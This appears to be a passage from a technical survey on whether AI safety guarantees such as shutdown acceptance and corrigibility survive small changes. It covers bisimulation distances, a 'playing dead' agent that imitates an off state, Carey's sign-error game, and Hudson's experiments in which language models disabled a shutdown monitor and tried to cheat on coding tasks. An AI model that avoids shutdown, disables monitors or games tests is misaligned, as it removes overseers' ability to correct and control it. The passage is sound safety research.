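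A comfortable margin at one moment may not last. Renganathan gives an exact formula for a quantity that moves at random with no trend (Brownian motion). If it starts at x, the probability that it stays at or above a limit L for a time T is 2Φ((x − L)/(σ√T)) − 1. Suppose the robot's distance from a person varies this way, with σ = 1. Starting from 5 metres, it stays at or above 2 metres for four seconds with probability 0.87, and for nine seconds with probability 0.68. Starting from 2.4 metres, the probability for four seconds is 0.16.

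These results compare two runs that are already close, and do not show that a small change at the start leads to similar runs. If a drop in the score from 0.62 to 0.59 makes the pausing agent delete a database, the runs with and without the drop soon differ greatly, and Δ is large. To bound that difference, one must compare the decision processes that produce the runs. Renganathan also leaves the operator "until" for later work, although one needs it to write "the agent does not act until a person approves". The margin of "always, for the next ten minutes" depends on what happens in those ten minutes, so a monitor cannot compute it in time to prevent a violation.

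### When an assumption is slightly violated

Many safety guarantees depend on an assumption. For example, a developer might promise that if the operator always answers requests, the agent always waits for approval. In ordinary temporal logic, one unanswered request makes "always answers" false. The conditional is then true whatever the agent does, so the agent could stop waiting for approval without breaking the promise.

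Robust linear temporal logic, which Paulo Tabuada and Daniel Neider introduced in 2016, closes this loophole. It distinguishes five degrees to which "always p" can hold over an endless run:

1. p holds at every moment.
2. p fails at some moments, but from some point on it always holds.
3. p keeps failing, but also keeps holding again.
4. p holds at some moments, but from some point on it never does.
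5. p never holds.

A conditional "if always p, then always q" is fully true only if q ranks at least as high as p on this scale, so a small violation of the assumption allows only a small violation of the guarantee. For example, if the operator misses a few requests and then answers all the rest, the agent may fail to wait a few times, but from some point on it must always wait.

This logic needs no distance, so the choice of units doesn't matter. But its degrees are coarse, since one missed request and a million both count as the second degree. The agent's failures also need not coincide with the operator's, and a single failure to wait could delete the database. No one can tell from a finite log whether a violation was the last, so the five degrees are more useful for designing an agent than for monitoring one.

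### Distances between properties

All of these numbers except the five degrees depend on a distance between states, but a small change in raw data can make a large difference to what matters, or none. *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures distances between properties of the data. Its definition requires the distance between the properties of two outputs to be at most k times the distance between the properties of their inputs, for some constant k.

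Their main examples come from computer security. In one, a program inserts the user's input into a database query. A legitimate input is an identifier that selects at most one row, but an attacker can type "3 OR 1 = 1", which is true for every row and so returns the whole table. The input is measured by its number of logical operators and the output by its number of rows, so one extra operator can change the output from at most one row to, say, a million. The program could satisfy the definition only with an enormous k, which exposes the weakness.

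In another example, a malware detector counts suspicious patterns in a file and reports the count in bands of ten. Editing a few bytes should change the reported band by a bounded amount, and reordering the bytes shouldn't change it. Campion and colleagues keep the property and the distance separate, rather than building the second requirement into a special distance between files, so that a user can change one without the other and compare the result with existing notions from program analysis.

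Sharp decisions are still a problem under this definition. If pausing and acting are a distance of 1 apart, no k works for the pausing agent, because scores arbitrarily close to 0.6 lead to different choices. If scores are rounded to two decimals, k = 100 works, but it lets the agent switch between any two neighbouring scores. With k = 0, any two inputs a finite distance apart must have outputs at distance 0. Campion and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to robustness against disturbances of every size. On a space where all distances are finite, this is as restrictive as Theorem 1.

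The definition also makes it harder to reason about systems with several parts. If two ordinary functions each have a limit on how fast their outputs can change, so does their composition. This can fail when stability is defined by properties, because the scoring software might preserve one property of a situation while the agent's decision depends on another. Campion and colleagues give proof rules for what must match at each step.

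Someone still has to choose the properties. Campion and colleagues point out that file length would be a bad choice for the malware detector, because "aaaa" and "bbbb" have the same length but may contain very different numbers of suspicious patterns. For prompts to a language model, the natural property is what the user is asking for, but there is no agreed way to compute it.

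## Does an agent that accepts shutdown still accept it after small changes to its environment or objective?

An agent's choices affect the situations it faces later, so a small change at one step can lead to a very different run. Predicting whether an agent that accepted shutdown in testing will also accept it in a slightly different setting requires comparing the two settings, including the choices each one offers, the rewards for those choices and where they lead.

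### Decision processes and policies

The usual model of such a setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability of each next situation given the current one and the action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ (gamma) below 1. A reward k steps in the future counts γᵏ times as much as a reward now. The literature calls the situations "states", but so far we have used "state" to mean the whole process, because the process is what varies.

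A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Its value in a situation is the total discounted reward it earns on average from there. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every situation, and an ε-optimal policy falls short of that by less than ε. The model assumes a fixed policy. It can still describe an agent that learns while it runs if the agent's memory counts as part of the situation, but the number of situations then grows enormously.

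### From exact bisimulation to a distance

Two situations are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to bisimilar situations. Nothing that happens later can then distinguish them. Suppose submitting a piece of work succeeds with probability 0.5 in one situation and 0.501 in another. These situations are not bisimilar, but the same would be true if the second probability were 0.9, so bisimilarity cannot show whether a change is small.

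In 2004, Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup replaced the relation with a distance, which Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, use to study shutdown. The distance between situations s and t is

d(s, t) = the largest value, over all actions a, of c_R · |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + c_T · W(P(s, a), P(t, a)).

R is the reward and P is the distribution of next situations. The weights c_R and c_T add up to 1, and c_T is at least γ. W is the smallest total obtainable when moving probability to turn one distribution into the other, where each unit moved from situation u to situation v adds d(u, v) to the total. The distance d therefore appears on both sides of the equation, and Ferns and colleagues proved that a solution always exists.

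Suppose c_R = 0.1, c_T = 0.9, and the reward at every later step is 1 after success and 0 after failure. The distance x between success and failure then satisfies x = 0.1 + 0.9x, so x = 1. Changing the probability from 0.5 to 0.501 moves 0.001 of probability over a distance of 1, so the distance between the two situations is 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009. If the second probability were 0.9, the distance would be 0.36. Bisimilar situations have distance 0.

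The distance between two processes is the largest gap that remains after matching each situation with its nearest counterpart in the other process. The processes can have different numbers of situations, so splitting one situation into two nearly identical ones counts as a small change. One weakness, which Gunter and colleagues point out, is that doubling every reward can put the new process far from the original, even though the agent's preferences are unchanged.

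### Shutdown by near-optimal agents

Gunter and colleagues focus on shutdown because an agent that is switched off has no power, so almost any power-seeking agent would avoid being switched off. They label some situations as safe, such as those where the agent is off, and assume that the agent cannot leave them. A process is (N, ε)-safe if every ε-optimal policy reaches a safe situation within N steps on average, from any starting situation.

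The theorem concerns agents that are nearly optimal for a known reward. If a process M is (N, ε)-safe, there is some δ between 0 and 1 such that every process M′ less than δ away from M is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe, provided that every unsafe situation in M′ is more than √δ away from every safe one.

The proof first merges bisimilar situations and sets δ below half the smallest distance between those that remain. Each situation in M′ then has exactly one counterpart in M. A policy within ε/2 of optimal in M′ corresponds to a policy within ε of optimal in M, and that policy reaches safety within N steps on average. Since the matched transition probabilities differ only slightly, the average time in M′ is at most one step longer.

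This leaves more room for change when the agent shuts down quickly. An agent that shuts down with probability 0.1 at each step takes ten steps on average, and the average stays within eleven steps as long as the probability drops by no more than 0.009. If the probability is 0.01, the average is a hundred steps, and a drop of 0.0001 is enough to add one more step.

Because δ depends on the process, the result is closer to topological stability than to stability with a fixed margin. The chain argument behind Theorem 1 also does not apply to it, because each application of the result weakens the guarantee. After ten small changes, only (N + 10, ε/1024)-safety is guaranteed, and the largest change permitted next may also be smaller.

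The definition of safety is weak. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown to every step makes any process count as safe with N equal to a million. The definition also allows an agent to resist shutdown for a while, as long as it shuts down eventually. A designer can tighten the definition, for example by counting only shutdown within five minutes of deployment as safe. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines a stricter property, shutdown instructability. An agent with this property always shuts down on request, makes sure that a request comes whenever continuing would do more harm than good, and never causes harm by shutting down. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not include the first two requirements.

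### Playing dead

The condition that unsafe situations are some distance from safe ones is essential, as Gunter and colleagues show with an agent that "plays dead". They start from a safe process in which the agent ends in an off state that gives a reward of 0 forever, and add an imitation of that state. In the imitation, one action gives a tiny reward q and leads back to work with probability q. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. They then redirect every transition into the off state to the imitation.

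With γ = 0.9, the distance between the imitation and the real off state is at most q/(0.1 + 0.9q).

| q | Distance from the real off state, at most | Average time before the agent leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0099 | 1,000 steps |
| 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 100,000 steps |

A small enough q makes the new process arbitrarily close to the old one, yet no policy in the new process ever reaches the off state. If such processes are allowed, an arbitrarily small change can make a safe agent unsafe, so safety is not even topologically stable. This happens because the distance between processes discounts late events. An escape after 100,000 steps barely affects that distance, but the average time to shutdown is not discounted and becomes infinite.

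The agent in this construction cannot reach the real off state, so it is not choosing the imitation over the real one. A practical counterpart would be an off switch that someone has rewired to put the machine on standby. If both states were available, an optimal agent would still prefer the imitation, because its reward is slightly more than 0. Gunter and colleagues compare this behaviour to digital organisms that played dead in evolution experiments.

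### Shutdown by language models

A language model is not an optimal agent for any known reward, and it gives every output some probability, so it may never be certain to shut down. Gunter and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem about a fixed policy. The actions are the tokens (pieces of words) that the model can produce. A situation consists of an embedding (the list of numbers by which one of the model's layers represents its input) and facts about the world that the model cannot see. They now measure safety by S, the probability that the model eventually shuts down.

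They measure a change to the process by

½ · n · b · (total movement of the embeddings) + (total change in the transition probabilities),

where n is the number of situations and b is a bound on how fast the model's output probabilities change as an embedding moves. For small enough changes, S falls by less than B times the size of the change, where

B = k · (1/(1 − λ)) · (1 + 1/(1 − λ)).

Here k is the number of safe situations, and λ (lambda) is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities among the unsafe situations from which shutdown is possible. If there is only one such situation, in which the agent is working, λ is the probability that the agent is still working after one more step.

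If that agent shuts down with probability 0.1 per step, λ is 0.9 and B is 10 × 11 = 110. Suppose a change moves 0.001 of probability per step from "keep working" to a trap in which the agent never shuts down. Two probabilities change by 0.001 each, so the size of the change is 0.002 and the bound allows S to fall by up to 0.22. S actually falls from 1 to 0.1/0.101, or about 0.99. If the shutdown probability is 0.01 per step instead, S falls by about 0.09, but B is 10,100 and the bound exceeds 1, so it gives no information.

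The theorem implies that S is lower semicontinuous, which means that a small enough change cannot lower it by much. A small change can still make S jump upwards. For example, an agent in a trap has no chance of shutting down, but if a change adds even a tiny probability of leaving the trap for the off state, the agent will eventually take that exit, and S goes from 0 to 1. The processes that shut down with probability above 0.99 form an open set, so any small enough change to one of them leaves its probability above 0.99. An arbitrarily small change may push a process from 0.99 or below to above 0.99, but a designer who wants the agent to shut down would welcome that.

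This theorem needs no condition against playing dead, because the distance it uses compares transition probabilities one by one. Redirecting every path that led to the off state to an imitation of it therefore counts as a large change, however similar the two states look.

Gunter and colleagues also consider changing the mix of starting situations while keeping the process the same. S depends linearly on this mix, so moving 1% of the starting probability to other situations changes S by at most one percentage point, whatever the process.

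### A sign error in the objective

The bisimulation distance includes rewards, so the theorem for near-optimal agents also covers small changes to the objective. But a small coding error can cause a large change in the reward. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programmer gets one sign wrong.

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a machine tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing what that reward is, and learns about it from what the person does. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that such a machine has a reason to obey a shutdown instruction, even without special code for shutdown, because the instruction is evidence that continuing would be bad.

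In Carey's game, only the person knows a number θ (theta), which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The machine can take a risky action with a reward of 2 − 52θ or a safe one with a reward of 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error changes the machine's formula for the risky action's reward to 2 + 52θ.

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action, true reward | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, reward with the sign error | 2 | 54 |
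| Safe action | 1 | 1 |

The faulty machine prefers the risky action for either value of θ, so it takes that action whatever the person's orders reveal about θ. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Even if the person gives the best possible orders, the average result is −1.05. Adding a shutdown option does not help, because the faulty machine ignores the instruction to shut down for the same reason.

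If the programmer instead hard-codes the machine to shut down on request, the person can first order the safe action, then order shutdown if the machine disobeys. This earns 1 in the 90% of cases without the error and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. The gain disappears if the machine can avoid the situation in which the button works, because a faulty machine will then do so.

Carey first tries a large reward for shutting down, but this doesn't help because a correctly programmed machine would shut down too. He also tries Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference, which makes the reward for shutting down equal to the reward the machine expects from continuing. Tiny side effects then determine what the machine does. It leaves the button alone if avoiding shutdown would slightly reduce its reward, but avoids shutdown if it can reuse some of the button's parts for another purpose. Indifference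 thus places the machine on a decision boundary, where an arbitrarily small change in incentives can switch its behaviour.

The earlier theorems do not cover this game because they assume that the machine's beliefs about the person's reward are correct. *Human Control* later listed four conditions under which a CIRL agent shuts down whenever it is certain that a vigilant person would request it. The agent must control whether it shuts down, know what the person has observed, and be able to work out the person's values, and the person must never request shutdown needlessly. Even then, the agent must correctly turn the person's values into rewards, which a sign error prevents. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on something like one small, verified module rather than on the correctness of everything the agent believes.

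### Five separate objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the single reward with five scores, which he calls utility heads. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In each round of his model, an assistant can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. Its total utility is a weighted sum of the heads, with weights far enough apart that the more important heads outweigh the less important ones. The weights below are one choice that meets his conditions.

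| Head | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching itself off | 210 |
| Access to the switch | 0 if the off switch stays as reachable as before, otherwise negative | 102 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 | 101 |
| Low impact | 0 if other goals stay as achievable as before, otherwise −1 | 100 |
| Task | between −1 and 1 | 1 |

An assistant that waits instead of acting gains 2 × 210 = 420 points for deference. It can lose at most 202 for truthfulness, 100 for impact and 2 for the task, so its total score rises by at least 116. Telling the truth instead of lying raises the total by at least 100, and avoiding a high-impact message raises it by at least 98. Nayebi calls these margins Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃.

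The argument uses only the size of the task reward, so it still holds if Carey's sign error is in the task head. The assistant would pursue the wrong task but still wait for approval. A sign error in the deference head would make it stop waiting. The design therefore comes close to Carey's recommendation, because its safe behaviour relies on only a few heads being correct, and those heads do not depend on the task.

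Deference also doesn't ensure a good outcome. Nayebi gives the example of an overseer who approves everything, including actions that are worse than shutting down. An assistant that always waits for this person's approval is corrigible but still harmful.

### What happens to the guarantee over many rounds?

Real heads would be learned and therefore imperfect, so Nayebi's theorems allow two kinds of error. The model error, ε_model, is the largest difference between the learned and the true total utility in any possible history. The control error, ε_ctrl, is the amount of true utility that the assistant's policy loses compared with the best policy. In a single round, the probability that the assistant acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has a high impact is at most

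(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model) · (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

With the weights above and both errors equal to 0.01, this is 0.14%. The errors are in the same units as the total utility, which here can range from −514 to 312, so an error of 0.01 is extremely small.

Over several rounds, an assistant might accept a loss now for a gain later. With a discount factor γ, the later gain can be as large as ε₀ = 2B_max · γ/(1 − γ), where B_max is the sum of the weights when the task reward lies between −1 and 1. The theorem requires every margin to exceed ε₀. The probability of at least one failure in T rounds is then at most

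(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1 − γ)) · (1/(Δ₁ − ε₀) + 1/(Δ₂ − ε₀) + 1/(Δ₃ − ε₀)) · (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹).

For γ = 0.05 and the same weights and errors, B_max is 514 and ε₀ is about 54.

| Rounds | Bound on the probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 6.6% |
| 3 | 133% |

The bound gives no information after three rounds. If the errors were a hundred times smaller, it would still be informative at four rounds, where it would be 27%. The bound grows so quickly because a late failure has little effect on the assistant's objective. With γ = 0.05, a loss in the third round counts only 0.0025 times as much as one in the first, so even a policy very close to optimal can fail in the third round.

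Raising γ slows this growth but breaks the other condition. Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for γ below 1/3, provided that the impact penalty is all or nothing. This limit is too high, because raising the weight for low impact forces the three weights above it to rise too, and they increase ε₀. Keeping all the weights in order requires γ below 1/11, so a reward in the next round counts for less than an eleventh of the same reward now, and the agent hardly plans ahead. Nayebi suggests capping rewards when γ is larger, but a cap on every round's total also limits what the assistant gains by waiting. The cap cannot make the proof work once γ reaches 1/2.

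The two error terms also overlap. Nayebi measures the control error in true utility, so it already includes any harm caused by errors in the learned heads, and the bound would hold without the model error. But a developer could only measure how well the policy does on the learned heads. If the control error were defined that way, the bound would need the model error, although a factor of 2 would suffice instead of 4.

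Nayebi derives a separate condition under which the person is better off than with immediate shutdown. This condition has no practical use because it requires the lowest expected task reward to equal the highest possible task reward, and even then it allows no error.

### Paying the agent before it acts

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) instead starts from almost any existing goal and changes the agent's reward for each choice. It treats shutdown as one kind of update to the agent's goal. It first lets the agent refuse, without penalty, updates that arrive through an official channel, so the agent has no reason to give up anything to prevent them in another way. It then sets the reward for each action to the value the action would have under the original goal if the agent refused all updates during that step, and adds a bonus if the agent accepts updates.

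The agent receives this reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, and the new goal gives no weight to later rewards. The agent therefore loses no reward by accepting an update. Hudson argues that, for the same reason, it gains nothing by tampering with its own goal.

In Hudson's example, an agent on a grid earns 32 for reaching a target, with a discount factor of 0.95. On the way, it crosses a tile that triggers a shutdown request with probability 0.9, unless the agent has first pressed a button that disables the request. Suppose the direct route takes ten steps, the detour to the button adds four, and the bonus is 8.

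| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 1.9 | 27.2 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 15.6 | 23.6 |

The agent takes the direct route under both goals, but it refuses shutdown under the original goal and accepts it under the new one. If a designer forbids refusal without changing the goal, pressing the button becomes the agent's best choice, as in Carey's game with the avoidable button.

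Hudson calls a goal corrigible if guaranteeing that it would survive official updates wouldn't change the agent's best actions. The main theorem is that the transformation makes every "basic" goal corrigible, meaning every goal that doesn't value the agent's having any particular goal. The second part of the theorem is that, up to the first update request, an agent with the transformed goal does as well on the original goal as an agent that pursues it directly. This part assumes that an action's consequences don't depend on the agent's goal.

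With the bonus, accepting still has the higher reward if the rewards for accepting and refusing are each off by less than 4. This margin is the same in every situation. That doesn't conflict with Theorem 1, because the agent is meant to accept everywhere, which makes acceptance a trivial behaviour. A sign error in the original goal would not affect the bonus.

Leaving the button alone has no such guaranteed margin. In the example, the agent loses 3.6 points by taking the detour, so small errors don't matter. But Hudson notes that nothing discourages an action that prevents updates without losing points, and recommends building the channel so that disrupting it always loses some. If disabling the channel helped with the task, the agent would do it, just as Carey's indifferent machine avoids a button with reusable parts. The goal would still count as corrigible, because the agent would not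 be acting *in order to* prevent shutdown, but the person would have lost the switch.

### Hudson's experiments

Hudson trained small neural networks in the grid world, with 64 runs for each method. When both shutdown tiles were active (one official, one not), transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89% of runs, close to the 90% in which a request would arrive. No other method exceeded 10%. Agents that could not refuse a request pressed the button for the official channel in 62.5% of runs. When neither tile was active, every transformed agent reached the target.

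A second experiment rewarded agents for picking fruit, and certain fruit triggered an update to a different goal. Ordinary agents refused 95% of the updates, while transformed agents accepted 98%. Agents given a large extra reward for accepting updates accepted 96%, but they often passed up a nearby ripe fruit to seek out an update.

Hudson also described the transformed goal in prompts to three language models and gave them coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor would shut a model down if its reasoning showed that it intended to cheat. Models that knew they could disable the monitor did so in 73% of cases under the ordinary goal and in 1% under the transformed one. They still tried to cheat about 90% of the time, so the prompt changed how they treated oversight but not what they were trying to do.

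These results support the claim about incentives more than any claim about stability. In the shutdown experiment, Hudson tested the agents on four combinations of active and inactive tiles, and they had already trained on all four. The language models received their goal as text, and Rodríguez Salgado's experiments show how much a single added sentence can change a model's choices.

### Can anyone check the assumptions?

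For a small simulated process with known rewards, someone could check the assumptions of the theorem about near-optimal agents directly, but the computation required rises steeply as the process grows. With a thousand situations in each process and ten actions, the worst-case formula that Gunter and colleagues cite gives more than 10¹⁷ operations, before multiplying by the number of rounds needed for accuracy. If every action has only one possible outcome, the figure falls to about ten million. In an open environment, checking the condition against playing dead is harder than doing this computation, because the condition covers every situation in the deployed process, including any that the developers forgot to model, such as a standby mode.

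Parts of the theorem about language models are easier to test. Developers can run a model many times in a sandbox and count how often it shuts down. If it shuts down in all of 3,000 independent runs, they can be 95% confident that the probability of shutdown is at least 99.9%. They can also measure how far the embeddings move between testing and use. But the bound depends on the number of situations, n. With n = 1,000 and b = 1, moving a single embedding by 0.001 counts as a change of 0.5, which is too large for the bound to be useful. Gunter and colleagues add that a more capable model will distinguish tests from real use more sharply, so its embeddings for the two will be further apart.

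A developer can easily inspect the five-headed assistant's weights and discount factor, but the model error is harder to check because it is the largest error over all possible histories. The paper's abstract refers to mean-squared error, which a developer could estimate from samples, but the proofs use the largest error. The average can be tiny even if the deference head is badly wrong on a few inputs, like the adversarial examples of Szegedy and colleagues. Checking the finished agent by brute force doesn't solve the problem, since Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever break the rules.

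The corrigibility transformation has no error terms to estimate, because its theorems describe an agent that acts optimally on exact values. In practice, a second part of the network would have to predict those values, and nobody can yet confirm that a trained network ignores later rewards. Engineers could verify that the official channel works and that every known way of disrupting it lowers the agent's reward. But Hudson designed the method for cases in which nobody can list all the ways of preventing an update, and in those cases engineers cannot establish that every one of them lowers the reward.

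## Does a safety judgment survive new evidence?

A developer who has seen an agent shut down in all 3,000 test runs may judge it safe, and then receive a report that suggests otherwise. The agent may not have changed, but the evidence has, and the developer's judgment may or may not change with it. Logicians have studied how judgments respond to new evidence since the 1980s, under the name belief revision.

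Suppose the pausing agent proposes to delete some old files, and an inspector has to judge whether deleting them would do harm. There are four possibilities.

| State | Does anyone need the files? | Is there a backup? | Could a program rebuild them? | Does deletion do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | no | irrelevant | irrelevant | no |
| w₂ | yes | yes | no | no |
| w₃ | yes | no | yes | no |
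| w₄ | yes | no | no | yes |

### Two inspectors with the same belief

Two inspectors, Ann and Ben, believe w₁, so both judge deletion harmless. Ann's next most plausible possibility is w₂, and Ben's is w₃. Then they learn that someone needs the files. Ann concludes that there is a backup. Ben concludes that there is none, but that a program could rebuild the files. They held the same beliefs about the files beforehand, so nobody could have predicted the disagreement from those beliefs alone.

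The traditional semantics for belief has a worse problem. Like Kripke's semantics for "necessarily φ", it counts "Ann believes φ" as true when φ is true in all the states that a fixed relation links to the present one. Since Ann believes that w₁ is the actual state, the relation links every state to w₁ alone. If the news that someone needs the files removes w₁ from the model, no linked state is left, and every statement is trivially true in all linked states. Ann would then believe both that deletion does harm and that it doesn't. *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change* (van Benthem and Smets, 2015) avoids this by using models that also record which states a person would turn to next.

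A plausibility model ranks the states from most to least plausible. Two states may tie, but every non-empty set of states must have at least one most plausible member. A person believes φ if φ holds in the most plausible states. They believe φ conditionally on ψ, written B(φ | ψ), if φ holds in the most plausible of the states where ψ holds.

Let Ann's order be w₁, w₂, w₃, w₄ and Ben's w₁, w₃, w₄, w₂. Given that someone needs the files, both believe that deletion does no harm. If they also learn that no program can rebuild the files, only w₂ and w₄ remain. Ann still judges deletion harmless, because she ranks w₂ above w₄, but Ben now believes that it does harm. So a conditional belief can disappear when the condition becomes more specific. The example of the two inspectors also shows that conditional belief cannot be defined in terms of plain belief.

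### Safe belief

In the technical sense used in this literature, a belief is safe if no true information would overturn it. The word has nothing to do with harm. In a plausibility model, the definition is

□φ holds in state s if and only if φ holds in every state that is at least as plausible as s.

Suppose first that φ holds in every state at least as plausible as the actual state s. True information never rules out s, so whatever Ann learns, the most plausible remaining states are at least as plausible as s. Then φ holds in all of them, and Ann still believes it. Conversely, suppose that φ fails in some state t that is at least as plausible as s. If Ann learns the true information "s or t", then t is among the most plausible remaining states, so she no longer believes φ.

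Suppose the actual state is w₂. Ann's belief that deletion does no harm is safe, because it is true in w₁ and w₂. Ben has the same true belief, but his isn't safe, because he ranks the harmful state w₄ above w₂. He loses the belief when he learns, correctly, that someone needs the files and that no program can rebuild them. Van Benthem and Smets call such cases "misleading with the truth".

Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets introduced safe belief as an operator in *A qualitative theory of dynamic interactive belief revision* (2008) to capture a version of what the philosopher Keith Lehrer called indefeasible knowledge. Robert Stalnaker had examined a similar account of knowledge in the 1990s. Safe belief lies between plain belief and a much stronger kind of knowledge that no information can overturn. The three differ as follows for Ann in w₂.

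| Attitude | States in which φ must be true | Example | What can overturn it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | the most plausible (w₁) | Nobody needs the files. | true or false information |
| Safe belief | those at least as plausible as the actual one (w₁ and w₂) | Deletion does no harm. | only false information |
| Knowledge | all four | If there is a backup, deletion does no harm. | nothing |

Very little counts as knowledge in the strongest sense, so it is of limited use to an inspector. But together with safe belief it is enough to define conditional belief. On a finite model, B(ψ | φ) is equivalent to

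¬K¬φ → ¬K¬(φ ∧ □(φ → ψ)),

where K stands for that kind of knowledge. In words, if φ is possible at all, then there is some φ-state such that ψ holds in every φ-state at least as plausible as it.

Inspectors cannot find out by reflection whether their beliefs are safe, because this depends on the actual state, and someone who believes φ always believes that this belief is safe. Ben, for example, takes w₁ to be the actual state, and in w₁ his belief that deletion does no harm would be safe. If a developer asked him whether any true finding could change his mind, he would wrongly say no.

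The guarantee also fails for false information. Van Benthem and Smets distinguish hard information, which permanently removes states, from soft information, which only changes their order. One rule for soft information moves all the states that fit a report ahead of all those that don't. Suppose a colleague wrongly tells Ann that the files would be lost for good. Under this rule, w₄ moves to the top of her order and she gives up her safe belief. She can return to w₂ later because reordering, unlike removal, keeps it in the model.

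### Statements that become false when someone announces them

The protection against true information is also limited to statements whose truth the announcement doesn't affect. Ann believes that nobody needs the files, and she knows that she believes this. When she learns that someone does need them, she stops believing it, so it is no longer true that she believes nobody needs the files, even though she knew this in the strongest sense.

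Some true statements become false when someone accepts them. "Someone needs the files, but Ann doesn't believe it" is true in w₂. If a colleague announces it and Ann accepts it, she then believes that someone needs the files, so the statement is false. It has the form of the Moore sentences behind Hornischer's second theorem.

The standard theory of belief revision, known as AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, requires people to believe whatever they have just learned. If Ann applied this rule to her colleague's statement, she would believe a falsehood. AGM avoids the problem by covering only beliefs about facts, not beliefs about beliefs. Van Benthem and Smets instead track what is true before and after the announcement. After a true announcement of φ, a person believes ψ exactly if they previously believed, conditionally on φ, that ψ would be true afterwards.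 If ψ is an ordinary fact, this is just B(ψ | φ).

Safety tests can depend on such statements. A tester may have established that an agent shuts down when nothing in its input indicates a test. The statement "nothing in the agent's input indicates a test" becomes false once someone adds it to the input. The tester's finding may still correctly describe the original test, but it doesn't cover how the agent behaves after the statement is added.

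### Evidence as open sets

A plausibility order shows how a person would revise a belief, but not what the belief is based on. In *Justified belief, knowledge, and the topology of evidence*, Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues (2022) derive beliefs from evidence. They represent each piece of evidence as the set of states that fit it, which must be non-empty. Evidence may be false, and two pieces may contradict each other. Evidence can include a person's default assumptions as well as observations and testimony.

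Much as Pichler and Tagliaferri did with clear cases, Baltag and colleagues use the smallest topology in which every piece of evidence is open. They then define four notions:

- An argument for P is a non-empty open set inside P.
- A justification for P is an argument that overlaps with every non-empty open set, so that no available evidence contradicts it. Topologists call such a set dense.
- A person believes P if there is a justification for P.
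- A person knows P if there is a justification for P that contains the actual state.

The interior of P is the largest argument for P, so P is believed if and only if its interior is dense. Knowledge in this sense is weaker than knowledge that nothing can overturn. It requires an argument that is true and consistent with all the other evidence, including false evidence.

This definition of belief improves on an earlier one by van Benthem and Eric Pacuit, which required P to follow from every strongest collection of consistent evidence. Suppose an inspector has an endless series of reports that an agent will make at least one request, at least two, at least three, and so on. Any finite number of these reports can be true together, but they cannot all be true if the total number of requests must be finite. The inspector would then believe everything, including contradictions, under the earlier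 definition. The new definition always gives consistent beliefs, and it agrees with the earlier one when the evidence is finite.

If the pieces of evidence are nested, each lying inside the next, they amount to a plausibility order, and knowledge is the same as safe belief. If they overlap without being nested, learning something true can make a person lose knowledge. Baltag and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Peter Klein. Loretta has carefully worked out her tax return and correctly believes that she owes $500. She asks her accountant to check the return. He means to reply that it contains no errors, but he leaves out the word "no". If Loretta read the letter, she would stop believing that she owes $500.

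Three states are enough to model this. In x₁, the actual state, she owes $500 and the letter wrongly reports errors. In x₂, she owes $500 and the letter correctly reports none. In x₃, she owes a different amount and the letter correctly reports errors. Her calculation supports {x₁, x₂}, and her trust in the accountant supports {x₂, x₃}. The two overlap in x₂, so her calculation is consistent with all her evidence. It is also correct, so she knows that she owes $500. Reading the letter adds the evidence {x₁, x₃}. Combined with her trust in the accountant, this leaves only x₃, which contradicts her calculation. She no longer has a justification for believing that she owes $500, although what she learned, that the letter reports errors, is true.

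Baltag and colleagues call new evidence misleading if combining it with old evidence produces a new falsehood, as the letter does. They prove that a person knows P if and only if there is some argument for P that the person would still believe after any single piece of non-misleading evidence. This answers critics who thought that requiring knowledge to survive every truth was too demanding. But whether evidence is misleading depends on the actual state, so Loretta cannot use the distinction to decide whether to ignore the letter.

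A verdict can also stay the same while the reasons for it change. Suppose an agent has no access to the database in state a, has access but always asks first in state b, and has access and doesn't ask in state c. It is harmless in a and b and harmful in c, and the actual state is a. An inspector has a log that wrongly shows access, which leaves {b, c}, and a report that wrongly describes the agent as having access and asking first, which leaves {b}. The inspector correctly believes that the agent is harmless, because {b} is consistent with the rest of the evidence. If someone then shows that the agent has no access, the report can no longer justify the verdict, but the weaker claim {a, b}, that the agent either has no access or asks first, still can.

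Baltag and colleagues use a model with this structure to show that a belief can survive all non-misleading evidence without being knowledge. The inspector's original reason was false, and no single reason would support the verdict after every possible piece of non-misleading evidence. The false reason may also affect other decisions. For example, an inspector who thinks that the agent always asks first might give it access to a second database. True but misleading evidence can also overturn the verdict. If the inspector learns that the agent never asks, which is true in a, the false log makes the agent look harmful.

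### What further observation can establish

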